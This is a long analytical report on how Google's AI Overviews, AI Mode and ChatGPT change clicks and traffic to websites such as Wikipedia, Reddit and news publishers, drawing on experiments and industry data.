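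It is hard to tell whether people ask a chatbot more questions than they stop asking Google. In July 2025, the signed-in ChatGPT users in the Comscore data sent an average of 30 messages each from their computers, or about seven a week. Long-standing adopters were making almost 14 fewer searches a week. These figures don't establish that people made fewer requests in total, because the message average includes casual users, who would have given up fewer searches than long-standing adopters.

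The largest gap in this evidence is phone use, because the adoption results all come from US desktop computers. A household that uses ChatGPT only in the phone app counts as not having adopted it, which would tend to hide a real fall in searches. The data also miss searches that move from the laptop to the phone, which would create a false fall. These studies can't show which error is larger.

The data also stop in July 2025. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that people may now switch faster, because AI Overviews have got them used to written answers without requiring a new tool. On the other hand, someone who gave up googling for ChatGPT in 2024 and has since moved to AI Mode would count as growth in search in Google's figures.

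## How many clicks does an AI summary take from the pages it appears above?

When Google shows an AI Overview, people click through to outside websites about 40 percent less than they would without it, according to Agarwal and Sen's randomized experiment. Most searches in the experiment brought up no overview, so the loss across all searches was about 16 percent. Websites lose these clicks even if nobody leaves Google for a chatbot.

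### Hiding the overview

Agarwal and Sen recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 entered the study, according to PPC Land. Participants had to use Chrome as their only browser, and their history for the previous 20 days had to show at least 10 visits to Google and 25 different websites. This kept out people who used the computer mainly to answer surveys. The researchers also removed 19 people who rate search results for Google as paid work, because they don't search like ordinary users.

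For two weeks, 396 participants saw Google as usual, while the browser extension hid overviews from another 374. The extension recorded each overview it hid, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups. In the table, an "affected search" is one where Google showed an overview or would have shown one without the extension. Agarwal and Sen released the paper in April 2026 and revised it in June.

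| | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Searches recorded in the two groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share of searches affected | 42% | 41% |
| Outside clicks per affected search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Outside clicks per affected search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Reduction in clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click share, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click share, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |

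The revision barely changed the main results. In the June version, websites got 37 clicks per 100 affected searches with the overview and 62 without it.

Searches that drew no overview served as a placebo test. In the April version, people who saw Google as usual averaged 0.63 outside clicks on these searches and the other group averaged 0.66, a gap small enough to be chance. Over 95 percent of participants in both groups said they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so few of them can have clicked more just to please the researchers.

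The effect also reversed when the groups swapped. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen says about 60 percent of participants kept the extension after the two weeks they were paid for. The researchers then hid overviews from the people who had been seeing them, whose clicks rose, and restored them for the others, whose clicks fell. People seem to adjust within days, though over a longer period they might learn to scroll past overviews or rely on them more.

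The other randomized experiment that Liu cites, by Wang and colleagues, found a similar reduction. But in a laboratory study, *Generative AI Summaries Do Not Increase User Engagement*, Rolon-merette, Yuzan Guo and colleagues (2025) gave participants tasks to complete on search pages with and without AI summaries, and found no significant difference in website traffic. People given a task in a laboratory may keep clicking when they would have stopped at home, so the field experiment is a better guide to ordinary searching.

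### Which clicks disappear

Nearly all the lost clicks came from searches where the overview was at the top of the page. It appeared there more than 80 percent of the time in the April version and 87 percent in the June version. In those cases, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview appeared lower down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it.

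This doesn't prove that moving overviews down the page would save the clicks. Google chooses where to put each one, and it may put them lower on searches where people already have a particular website in mind. Agarwal and Sen did not assign the position at random, so their study can't separate the two explanations.

The first ordinary result lost the most. It received 0.12 clicks per search with an overview at the top, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview, a fall of almost half. This helps explain why some industry estimates are higher than 40 percent. Ahrefs, for example, looked only at top-ranking pages and put the loss at 58 percent in February 2026. Its method is weaker, since it did not assign overviews at random.

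The type of search matters too. In the June version, informational searches made up 71 percent of the total, and hiding the overview gave websites 0.26 more clicks on each affected one. The researchers detected no change when people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something, but they had fewer of those searches. Google also showed overviews much less often on them, at 15 percent of searches for a particular site and 6 percent of searches with a purchase or similar action in mind, compared with 53 percent of informational searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. A site that explains how to treat moss therefore has more to lose than a shop that sells moss killer.

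Clicks on advertisements did not change detectably, but Agarwal and Sen caution that they measured ad clicks less precisely because there were so few, about 2 per 100 affected searches.

The third group, which the extension sent to AI Mode for every search, clicked even less, making 0.36 outside clicks per search compared with 0.53 for people who used Google as usual. The gap per question is probably larger, because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search.

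The AI Mode results are only exploratory because so many people dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that switched Google back to a plain list of links. Those who stayed were probably more comfortable with written answers than those who left, and so perhaps already less inclined to click.

### From affected searches to all searches

With the April figures, clicks across all searches fall by 0.42 × 0.38, or about 16 percent, so people would have to search about 19 percent more to keep total clicks the same. The June figures give almost the same result.

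This calculation assumes that affected searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as other searches. That is nearly true, since people made 0.61 outside clicks per affected search and 0.66 per other search when the extension hid the overviews. Agarwal and Sen also measured clicks over all searches directly and found 0.52 per search when overviews were shown and 0.64 when they were hidden, a fall of 19 percent. Some of that gap comes from the small difference on placebo searches, which is probably due to chance, so 16 percent is the better estimate.

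Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in how often people searched, but their estimate is imprecise. Over two weeks, people with overviews made an average of 98 searches, about 5 more than people without them, with a margin of error of about 17 in either direction. Overviews could therefore have reduced searching by a tenth or increased it by more than a quarter, a range that includes the 19 percent rise needed to break even.

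Total clicks per person are more informative, because they include clicks from any extra searches. Over the two weeks, people who saw overviews made about 16 outside clicks on affected searches, while people who didn't see them made 23.5. On other searches, the two groups made 35.4 and 36.6. Across all searches, that is 51 clicks with overviews and 60 without, or about 15 percent fewer with overviews. The difference on affected searches is too large to be chance. The overall difference is less certain, because people vary so much in how many other searches they make.

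Extra searching can make up for lost clicks. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who used the search box on The Washington Post's website in late 2024. Some readers saw the usual list of articles, and others also saw an AI answer above it with links to up to five Post articles. Readers with the AI answer opened 18 percent fewer articles per search but searched 29 percent more often, so they opened about 6 percent more articles per person.

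Those extra searches all took place on the Post's own site, where every link led to a Post article. Lee and colleagues warn that Google may keep follow-up searches on its own site, and that any additional clicks may go to other publishers. The Post's readers had already chosen to visit a newspaper, whereas someone who asks Google how long to boil an egg may not want to read anything. Still, the experiment shows that a written answer can encourage people to keep searching, and that a two-week study of a few hundred people could miss an increase of this size.

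The 16 percent figure will change as Google changes how often overviews appear. Similarweb, cited by Liu, estimated that they appeared on 43 percent of US searches in mid-2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier, but Ahrefs's figure is only a little over 20 percent. If overviews reduce clicks by 40 percent on the searches where they appear, websites would lose 8 percent of their clicks from Google at 20 percent coverage and 24 percent at 60 percent coverage. People would have to search nearly a third more to make up for the larger loss.

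Those projections assume that new overviews will reduce clicks as much as existing ones do, which may not be true. In a crawl of US desktop results on September 29, 2026, Ahrefs found overviews on 83 percent of searches for brand names, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). A person who types the name of a bank usually wants the bank's website, and Agarwal and Sen found no measurable loss of clicks on searches of this kind. Coverage could therefore rise much faster than the number of lost clicks.

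AI Mode has added only a little to the loss so far. If 6.8 percent of searches move from ordinary results pages to AI Mode, and each brings 0.36 clicks instead of 0.53, total clicks fall by about another 2 percent.

### Were the lost clicks worth having?

Google has responded to figures like these by saying that the remaining clicks are better. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has described clicks from pages with overviews as "higher-quality clicks" and says that overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page, picks up a fact and leaves. If so, a website could lose many visits but little of value. Google has not published data to support this claim. It separately says that its total clicks to websites have held roughly steady.

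Agarwal and Sen tested the claim about quality in their June version by looking at what people did after clicking through from an affected search. In both groups, about 4 in 10 clicks that opened in the same tab ended with a return to the results page, and about 18 percent of visits ended within ten seconds without further interaction. Time spent on the site did not differ significantly between the groups either.

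The visits that overviews remove seem to be about as engaged as the ones that remain. Agarwal and Sen found that about 18 percent of visits in the group without overviews ended within ten seconds. That share should have been much higher if overviews mostly removed worthless visits, because about 40 percent of the group's clicks were extra ones that would not have happened with overviews. If half of those extra visits had ended within ten seconds, compared with 18 percent of the rest, the group's share of such short visits would have been about 31 percent.

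Reid's claim could still be right in a narrower sense. The extension could not track purchases or subscriptions, so a shop might get fewer visitors who each spend more. Google may also mean only the clicks on links inside the overview, which made up about 8 percent of clicks in the experiment, too few for Agarwal and Sen to examine separately. But any such explanation has to account for why the experiment found no difference in time on site or quick exits.

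Searchers reported no benefit from overviews. In a survey at the end of the two weeks, the two main groups gave nearly identical ratings for overall satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. The survey could detect large differences, since people sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction more than a full point lower on a five-point scale, but it probably could not detect small ones. Agarwal told Seufert that someone who found an overview slightly convenient might not remember it two weeks later. An overview that saves ten seconds could still be useful to millions of people without changing their ratings.

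### Wikipedia's smaller loss

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a much smaller fall on English Wikipedia, of about 5.5 percent using German articles for comparison and 4.8 percent using French ones. They put the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

Agarwal and Sen measured the effect of an overview on searches where it appears, while Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the change in all search traffic to English Wikipedia, including visits from people who saw no overview. Overviews were also much rarer in 2024 than in 2026.

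As a rough estimate, suppose that overviews reduce clicks by 40 percent, that they appeared on 18 percent of US searches, as they did in March 2025, and that only American readers, who are 40 percent of Wikipedia's total, saw them. Wikipedia's search traffic would then fall by 0.40 × 0.18 × 0.40, or about 3 percent. By comparison, 5 percent looks a little high.

Several things could explain the difference. People often reach Wikipedia through the informational searches that produce the most overviews. Google also extended overviews to Britain and India in August 2024 and to more than 100 countries in October, so many English readers outside the United States saw them during the later months of the study. English readers may also have taken up chatbots faster than German and French readers, in which case overviews did not cause the whole fall.

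The April 2026 version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's paper gave a much larger figure, about 15 percent, and anyone who cites that figure is relying on the older analysis. That analysis counted all page views, not only visits from search engines, and compared English articles with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese ones. It also compared changes in the number of views instead of percentage changes, which matters a great deal when one edition is far larger than the others.

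Daily views of the average English article in that sample fell from 1,458 to 1,216, a loss of 242. The average article in the other four languages lost only about 21 views, but it had far fewer to begin with. Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves 221, or 15 percent of the original English traffic, so the method attributed almost the whole English decline to overviews. But English traffic fell by about 17 percent, while traffic to the other four editions combined fell by about 14 percent. Relative to the other editions, English traffic therefore fell only about 4 percent, which is close to the October estimates.

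The October estimates also have weaknesses. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Japanese articles for comparison, over a shorter period, the estimated loss rose to 16.5 percent. They treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction, because the Japanese edition has a very different audience. They also tested whether the result would hold if English and German traffic had diverged after May 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI. It holds if that divergence was up to 40 percent as large as the biggest one they saw before then, but a larger one could erase it. Five percent is a reasonable estimate for Wikipedia in 2024, but we can't infer from it what Wikipedia or any other site is losing now.

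Wikipedia may also have lost more than the estimate covers, because a person who arrives from Google often follows links to further articles, and those page views disappear along with the first visit. Overviews may have had the opposite effect on some other sites, since Liu mentions a study in which they raised activity in Reddit communities.

### Browsing records and zero-click counts

Before anyone had run an experiment, the best-known evidence came from a Pew Research Center study published in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* describes how Pew followed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits with an overview and 16 percent without.

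Google said that the study used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches. The researchers did not see the pages their participants saw, which is a real weakness. They reran the searches on April 10 and 11 and recorded which ones produced an overview, but Google may have shown something different in March. Any resulting errors would tend to make the two sets of pages look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the gap.

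A more serious worry is that Google shows overviews on questions that can be answered in a few lines, and people might not have clicked on a result for those searches anyway. Pew's team adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared, but the team does not claim that the overview caused the difference.

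Agarwal and Sen's data help show how much this worry matters. In the group that used Google as usual, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks and the rest averaged 0.63, which would suggest that overviews cut clicks by 40 percent. The randomized comparison in the same version of the paper gives 38 percent, so in early 2026 the difference between the two kinds of search hardly distorted the simpler comparison. It may have mattered more in March 2025, when Google showed overviews on fewer than half as many searches and favored questions. Even so, Pew's result was probably close to the truth.

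The click rates are much lower in Pew's study because its researchers counted only the next page a person visited, while Agarwal and Sen counted every outside click from the results page.

Zero-click counts cover many more searches but are weaker evidence of cause. According to SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), 68 percent of US Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60 percent in 2024. That figure combines the 39 percent of searches that led to no further action with the 29 percent that led to another search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*, so it doesn't show how many people found what they needed on Google's page. Someone who rewords a search twice and then opens a page adds two zero-click searches to the count. But SparkToro counts a visit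 to YouTube or Google Maps as a click, and only 232 unpaid clicks per 1,000 searches went to websites outside Google, down from 360 in 2024.

Overviews could account for the whole rise of nearly 8 points. In the experiment, they raised the zero-click share by 19 points on 41 percent of searches, or about 8 points across all searches. But before overviews existed, the share was already growing by about 2 points a year from roughly 45 percent in 2016, so perhaps half of the recent rise would have happened without them. SparkToro also changed data suppliers between 2024 and 2026, and people in the older panel used more ad blockers than average. Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* notes that the study doesn't separate the effect of overviews from other causes.

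SparkToro's figures include phones, which it assumes account for two thirds of searches, but leave out Google's app. Agarwal and Sen studied only desktop computers. Their results suggest that overviews reduce clicks when they are the first thing people see, and an overview can fill most of a phone's first screen. The loss on phones could therefore be larger than 40 percent.

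## Which websites do AI answers still send people to?

AI answers mostly send people to websites that offer something an answer can't, such as a working tool or other people to talk to. Pages whose facts fit into a paragraph get fewer visits. The best evidence comes from two studies, one of the links people follow from ChatGPT and one of what happened on the discussion site Reddit after Google began summarizing its threads.

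### How often people leave ChatGPT for a website

Shi and colleagues found that 74.4 percent of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it during the ten months studied, compared with 9.6 percent for Google. This is consistent with the services' referral rates, which were 5.4 percent for ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 percent for Google queries.

Each query is one page of Google results, while each session is one ChatGPT conversation, which ends when the household leaves it idle for more than an hour. A session may therefore contain one question or thirty, and longer conversations offer more chances to click. But many sessions are for tasks such as polishing a cover letter, where ChatGPT doesn't search the web or offer links.

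Changing the one-hour limit to thirty minutes or five hours made little difference. When the researchers counted single messages instead, using data from July 2025, a visit followed 1.3 percent of them. They also grouped Google queries into sessions and found that 55 to 83 percent led to a visit, compared with 4 to 12 percent of ChatGPT sessions, depending on what else people were browsing at the time. The gap remained within households that used both services. None of these checks shows what people asked, so some of the gap must reflect different tasks.

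The true share of ChatGPT sessions that lead to a website visit may be somewhat higher than 5.4 percent. The records contain 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and 168,111 visits from ChatGPT. If only 5.4 percent of the sessions produced all those visits, they averaged more than seven visits each, while Google queries that led to a visit averaged fewer than two. Some of the ChatGPT visits probably came from conversations that the records missed. ChatGPT also prompts some visits that are counted as Google's. For example, someone who reads about a hotel in ChatGPT and then googles its name reaches the hotel's site through Google. People used a search engine within half an hour of 79 percent of ChatGPT sessions.

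### Where the visits go

Sites for reference, work and study get a larger share of the visits from ChatGPT than of the visits from Google. For each type of site, the table shows how its share of visits from ChatGPT differs from its share of visits from Google.

| Type of site | Difference in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reference | +13.1 |
| Online tools | +8.8 |
| Academic research | +5.4 |
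| Software development | +4.7 |
| Social media, including video | −15.7 |

Shi and colleagues also grouped sites by how they make money. Sites funded mainly by advertising made up a smaller share of visits from ChatGPT than of visits from Google, by 27.5 percentage points. Nonprofit sites, subscription sites and free services with a paid upgrade made up larger shares.

A language model assigned these labels. To check them, one of the researchers independently labeled 100 of the sites. The two agreed on the business model for 87 sites and on the type of content for 79. The language model was least reliable on reference and news sites. The researcher agreed with only about half of its "reference" labels, so the 13.1-point figure is less certain than the advertising figure.

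Google sent about 187 times as many visits as ChatGPT in these data, so even a site whose share of ChatGPT's visits was ten times its share of Google's would have received about 19 visits from Google for each one from ChatGPT. A reference site can therefore rank high among the sites ChatGPT sends people to and still lose readers overall, if people ask ChatGPT questions that used to lead them to it through Google.

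### Spread out overall, but not for each household

Across all households, visits from ChatGPT were less concentrated on a few big sites than visits from Google. Shi and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each site's share of visits and adding up the results. They rescaled the total so that zero means every site gets an equal share and one means a single site gets every visit. Google's score was about 3.5 times ChatGPT's.

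The household data don't show that ChatGPT introduces each person to a wider range of sites than Google does. Among households with only one or two visits from each service in a week, the concentration index was about the same for both. Among those with at least ten from each, ChatGPT's visits were more concentrated, with an average index of 0.13 compared with 0.08 for Google.

Both results can be true if households have different favorites. Suppose a nurse, a programmer and a student each follow ten links from ChatGPT. The nurse opens a medical database eight times, the programmer a code library eight times, and the student a math site eight times. Each also visits each of the other two sites once. The index is 0.49 for each person, but zero for the group, because every site gets ten of the thirty visits. ChatGPT can therefore send specialist sites regular visitors without doing much to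 help people discover unfamiliar sites.

### Which sites AI search cites

A site can get clicks from an AI answer only if the answer links to it. Studies conflict on whether AI systems favor popular sites when citing sources.

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 11,372 real search queries through Google with locations set across 243 countries. They found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most popular sites and less often to less-visited ones. They warn that this could concentrate information production among big publishers. But in their supplement, they report that 23.3 percent of the sites cited in overviews fell outside the top million, compared with 21.2 percent of those in ordinary results. The finding for the least-visited sites therefore seems to depend on how the results are averaged.

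*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite using 11,500 queries from December 2025. The first source listed was one of the 1,000 most popular sites in 40.0 percent of AI overviews and 52.7 percent of ordinary results pages. Across all sources, the gap was only 1.3 percentage points. The two teams used different popularity rankings and different queries, which may explain the conflict.

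Other studies mostly agree with Grossman and colleagues. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) looked at trending searches in March and April 2026 and found that the five most-cited sites received 20 percent of the citations in overviews, while the top five in ordinary results received 47 percent of the links. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that 85 percent of the sites cited in overviews were among the million most popular, compared with 89 percent for ordinary results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that 25 sites received 30 percent of ChatGPT's citations, while 83 percent of the cited sites appeared only once or twice.

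AI overviews probably give little-known sites a slightly better chance of a link than ordinary search results do, but those sites aren't always better sources. On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than ordinary results did, and government services and university hospitals less often.

The text of overviews is less varied than the extracts on an ordinary results page, according to Aral and colleagues. They used a language model to measure how much the sentences within each kind of text differed in meaning, and overviews were less varied on every topic. The gap grew when the researchers had a program rewrite both kinds of text in the same way, so an overview's single writing style doesn't fully explain it. Some loss of variety is expected when a system writes one coherent answer. It matters more on a question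 such as whether to have knee surgery, where a reader might want to see doctors disagree.

Few people follow the links in an overview, so a citation is worth much less to a site than a visit, especially if the site depends on advertising. At least half of the cited pages that Xu and colleagues examined carried display ads.

### What happened on Reddit

Reddit may be an exception. Google's AI cited it more than any other site in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), and it seems to have gained participants as a result. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence so far that AI answers can expand activity on the sites they draw on.

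Reddit consists of many thousands of communities, each devoted to a subject such as cooking or personal finance, and some are for sexual content. Google lists these adult communities in its ordinary results, but its rules exclude them from AI Overviews, so researchers can use them as a comparison group on the same website, with the same software.

Zhang and colleagues tracked 70,683 general communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. They used difference-in-differences, with a starting date of August 15, 2024, when Google extended overviews to six more countries. Comments in the average general community rose by 12.6 a day, or 12.0 percent, relative to adult communities. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent. Since the two grew at about the same rate, the extra comments seem to have come mainly from additional people, not from regulars writing more.

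Smaller communities had the largest percentage gains. Comments rose by 56 percent in those with roughly 240 to 2,080 subscribers, but by only 10 percent in the largest quarter of communities. This fits the idea that overviews lead people to communities they wouldn't have found otherwise.

The study counts comments, not visits. Most people who read a thread never write in it, so comments could rise even while the number of readers falls. The study also found no clear change in new posts, which start a discussion.

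### Is the comparison fair?

Adult communities differ from general ones in ways that could affect the results. They averaged about 32 comments a day before August 2024, compared with 105 for general communities, and many exist mainly for sharing pictures. Few people write in both kinds. This helps the study because people drawn to a cooking community were probably not leaving an adult one, but it also means that activity in the two groups could have changed differently for reasons unrelated to Google.

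Of the estimated gain of 12.6 comments a day, 3.4 come from a decline in adult communities, where the average fell from 32.3 to 28.8. The average in general communities rose from 105.4 to 114.5. If adult communities were shrinking for reasons specific to them, the gain would be at most 9.2 comments, or 8.7 percent, and some of that could be Reddit's ordinary growth.

Zhang and colleagues considered one such reason, state laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages. They argue that these laws don't apply to Reddit, because too little of its content is sexual, and that people shut out of adult sites might even have moved to Reddit. They also searched Google by hand for 1,000 Reddit post titles and found no overview that cited adult Reddit content. This supports the study's design, but they ran the searches in April 2026, long after the period they studied.

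A change in Google's ranking of Reddit is a bigger concern. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and a ranking update in March sent the site much more traffic. The researchers tested both dates and found no sign that general communities gained more than adult ones in the following 30 days. But they didn't test any later update, including the broad one Google began rolling out on August 15, 2024, the study's starting date. If that update raised the ranking of advice threads but not adult pages, the result would look like an effect of AI Overviews.

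The result also holds only if there was little unrelated drift between the two groups. The rise in comments is no longer statistically significant if that drift after August 2024 was more than 30 percent of the largest shift seen before then. For the number of commenters, the limit is 50 percent.

The study is good evidence that overviews did not drive people away from Reddit's discussions, and moderate evidence that they brought some in. The 12 percent figure is much less certain.

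### Facts and experiences

English Wikipedia seems to have lost readers because of Overviews, while Reddit seems to have gained them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's latest estimate of Wikipedia's loss is about 5 percent of visits from search engines, while Zhang and colleagues cite the earlier figure of about 15 percent of page views. To explain the contrast between the two sites, Zhang and colleagues apply an idea that the economist Phillip Nelson published in 1970. Buyers can judge some goods before they buy, such as a plain white shirt, but have to try others, such as a restaurant meal. Zhang and colleagues argue that web pages differ in a similar way. A summary can state the capital of France, but it can only hint at what living in Paris is like, so it replaces the page for the first kind of question and works more like an advertisement for the page for the second.

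To test this, the researchers had Google's Gemini model sort the communities. It labeled a community fact-based if someone could get most of its value by reading the posts, without any comments or interaction, and experience-based otherwise. Experience-based communities gained 17.6 comments a day, compared with 7.7 for fact-based ones.

This supports the theory, with two reservations. The gains are counted in comments, so if experience-based communities were already busier, the difference between the groups would be smaller in percentage terms. The sorting rule also measures how much a community depends on conversation, which isn't quite the same as experience, so it puts picture galleries and jokes in the "fact-based" group with news and sports scores.

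### What changed after AI Mode

People use discussion sites partly because they can ask follow-up questions, which AI Mode also allows. Google released AI Mode worldwide on August 21, 2025, and Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December to see what changed after the release.

After AI Mode, experience-based communities lost most of their advantage over fact-based ones. They had gained 9.5 more comments a day than fact-based communities, and afterward there was no difference. Their advantage in the number of people commenting fell by 59 percent. Fact-based communities also lost some of their gain. Adding the estimates together gives a total gain for experience-based communities of about 17 comments a day before AI Mode and fewer than 5 after. By November, an overall gain across general communities was no longer detectable.

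The timing fits this explanation, since the gain held steady from April to July 2025 and fell only after the release. A gradual rise in people's trust in AI answers would probably have produced a slower decline. Britain's new age checks for adult content on Reddit, which began in late July, can't easily explain the decline either, because a drop in activity around adult content would have made the gain look larger.

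But AI Mode may not be the only cause. It handled only 6.8 percent of Google searches in October 2026, more than a year later. To erase nearly three quarters of the gain within months, it would have had to take over a very large share of the searches that led people to Reddit. Google or Reddit may have changed something else that autumn, and the study can't separate such changes from the effect of AI Mode. The gain from overviews seems to have been temporary, and conversational search is a plausible reason.

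### When does someone still need the page?

Both studies suggest that a site keeps its visits when only that site can meet the visitor's need. People who already know which site they want have no reason to ask a chatbot first, since they can go straight there or type the name into Google. This may explain why social media gets only a small share of the visits ChatGPT sends, even though people can only watch a YouTube video on YouTube.

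The principle applies to individual needs more than to whole websites. Neither study measured the following kinds of page separately, so these are predictions.

Dictionary pages are the easiest for AI answers to replace, because someone who wants to know what "usufruct" means needs one sentence and has little reason to visit the site after reading it.

AI answers can partly replace recipe pages. Quantities and oven temperatures fit easily into an answer, and overviews appear most reliably for "how" questions. Xu and colleagues found them on 84 percent of trending searches that began with "how". An overview may be all a cook needs to make pancakes, but someone attempting croissants for the first time may still want photographs of each fold, or a writer whose recipes have worked for them before.

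Product review sites are at greater risk of losing visits than their prominence in AI answers suggests. For US consumer electronics, *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that 92 percent of the sources in AI search were reviewers and other third parties, with almost nothing from Reddit or other social sites. But a shopper who only wants to know which dishwasher is quietest can get the reviewer's verdict from the AI answer without visiting the site. Shoppers still have a reason to visit if they want to see the test results or watch the machine running.

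Whether people still need an online calculator or other tool site depends on the task. A chatbot can work out a tip or a monthly loan payment, which may be why Shi and colleagues found signs that conventional searches led to fewer visits to tool sites once ChatGPT could search the web. Yet tool sites also received a larger share of the visits coming from ChatGPT than of those coming from Google. A chatbot can explain how to file a tax return, but the person still has to open the tax agency's form to submit it.

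People use discussion threads both to read and to take part. A nurse wondering whether night shifts get easier may not need the thread if she can read a summary of what a hundred other nurses wrote. If she wants to ask those nurses about her own ward, she has to post. But she can now ask AI Mode instead, and the Reddit results suggest that some people are satisfied with its answer.

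## How much traffic have publishers lost, and how much of the loss is due to AI?

Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40 percent fewer visits in July 2026 than in July 2025, according to Chartbeat, a firm whose software counts readers on thousands of news and media sites. AI probably caused about half of that fall, though its share could be much higher or lower. Publishers' total traffic has fallen much less, because most publishers get the majority of their page views from other sources.

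### The record

*Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the 40 percent fall was twice as steep as the fall the year before. That puts the earlier fall at about 20 percent, so publishers have lost slightly more than half of the Google visits they had in July 2024 (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 remaining).

Two companies have disclosed their own traffic losses: Reach, Britain's largest commercial news publisher (PPC Land, 2026), and the digital media company Ziff Davis, which said its organic Google referrals fell about 37% (Southern, 2026). *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) charts Similarweb's estimates for top US news sites. Older figures come from a Digital Content Next survey cited by Xu and colleagues, a Reuters Institute report summarized by the University of Oxford, and Chartbeat's *Navigating the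 New Traffic Landscape* (2026).

| Data from | Sample | Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat | Hundreds of publishers | Google Search referrals | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Chartbeat | Its network of sites | Page views from Google Search | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% |
| Chartbeat | Over 2,500 news sites | Google Search referrals | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% |
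| Reach | Its own sites | Google referrals | Year on year, reported July 2026 | −55% |
| Ziff Davis | Its own sites | Unpaid Google referrals | Reported November 2026 | About −37% |
| Digital Content Next | 19 member publishers | Google Search referrals | Eight weeks in May and June 2025, against a year earlier | −10% (median) |
| Similarweb | Top US news sites | Visits from all sources | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% |

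The 34 and 40 percent figures both include the second half of 2025, so adding or multiplying them would count part of the loss twice. Referrals dropped about 20 percent in the year to July 2025 but 34 percent in the year to December, so much of the decline came in the last months of 2025. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports similar timing in North America, where search supplied 21 percent of publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2025, 16 percent in the fourth, and 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The share then changed little, reaching 12 percent in the third quarter. Over the year, it fell in nine of Chartbeat's ten regions and rose only in Africa, from 41 to 46 percent.

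Small publishers seem to have lost the most. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) gives Chartbeat figures showing that search traffic fell over two years by 60 percent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47 percent at sites with 10,000 to 100,000, and 22 percent at larger ones. In its own report, Chartbeat describes the same three numbers as year-on-year changes, and the other published figures are consistent with either period. Over either period, the declines are not directly comparable with the 40 percent, because the data end by early 2026 and cover all search traffic, in which Chartbeat includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones.

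Some much larger figures measure only click-through rate, the share of people who click a link after seeing it. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89 percent (reported in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the worst case, and it doesn't mean that DMG lost 89 percent of its readers.

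### From search visits to total traffic

A 40 percent loss of search visits reduces a site's page views by 8 percent if search supplies a fifth of them, and by 20 percent if search supplies half. People Inc., which publishes *People* and *Better Homes & Gardens*, got more than half of its traffic from Google in early 2024 and 25 percent in early 2026, according to PPC Land. It was much more exposed to a fall in search traffic than a newspaper whose subscribers open its app every morning.

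Chartbeat calls the change a redistribution. Total page views across its network fell only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, and the company says they have held steady since. But page views can hold steady while visits fall, if people read more pages per visit. At news and media sites, the share of "internal" page views, where someone moves from one page of a site to another, grew from about 38 to 41 percent. If total page views at these sites also fell 6 percent, the number of times someone arrived at a site fell by about 10 percent.

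That is still far from the 30 percent fall in Similarweb's series. The series covers only US visits to top news sites, and it starts in the month of a presidential election, when news sites are unusually busy.

### What chatbots send back

Chatbots have replaced very little of the lost traffic. ChatGPT's referrals to sites in Chartbeat's network more than tripled during 2025, but all chatbots together supplied less than 1 percent of page views in data through February 2026. Their gain was therefore less than one percentage point, while search in North America lost eight points between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026.

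Some chatbot visits may be counted in other categories. Chartbeat calls visits with no record of their source "dark social." Links opened in apps often produce such visits. Dark social grew from 7 percent of traffic in 2024 to 10 percent in January 2026. Even if chatbots had produced all of that growth, which is unlikely, it would not have offset the loss of search traffic in North America.

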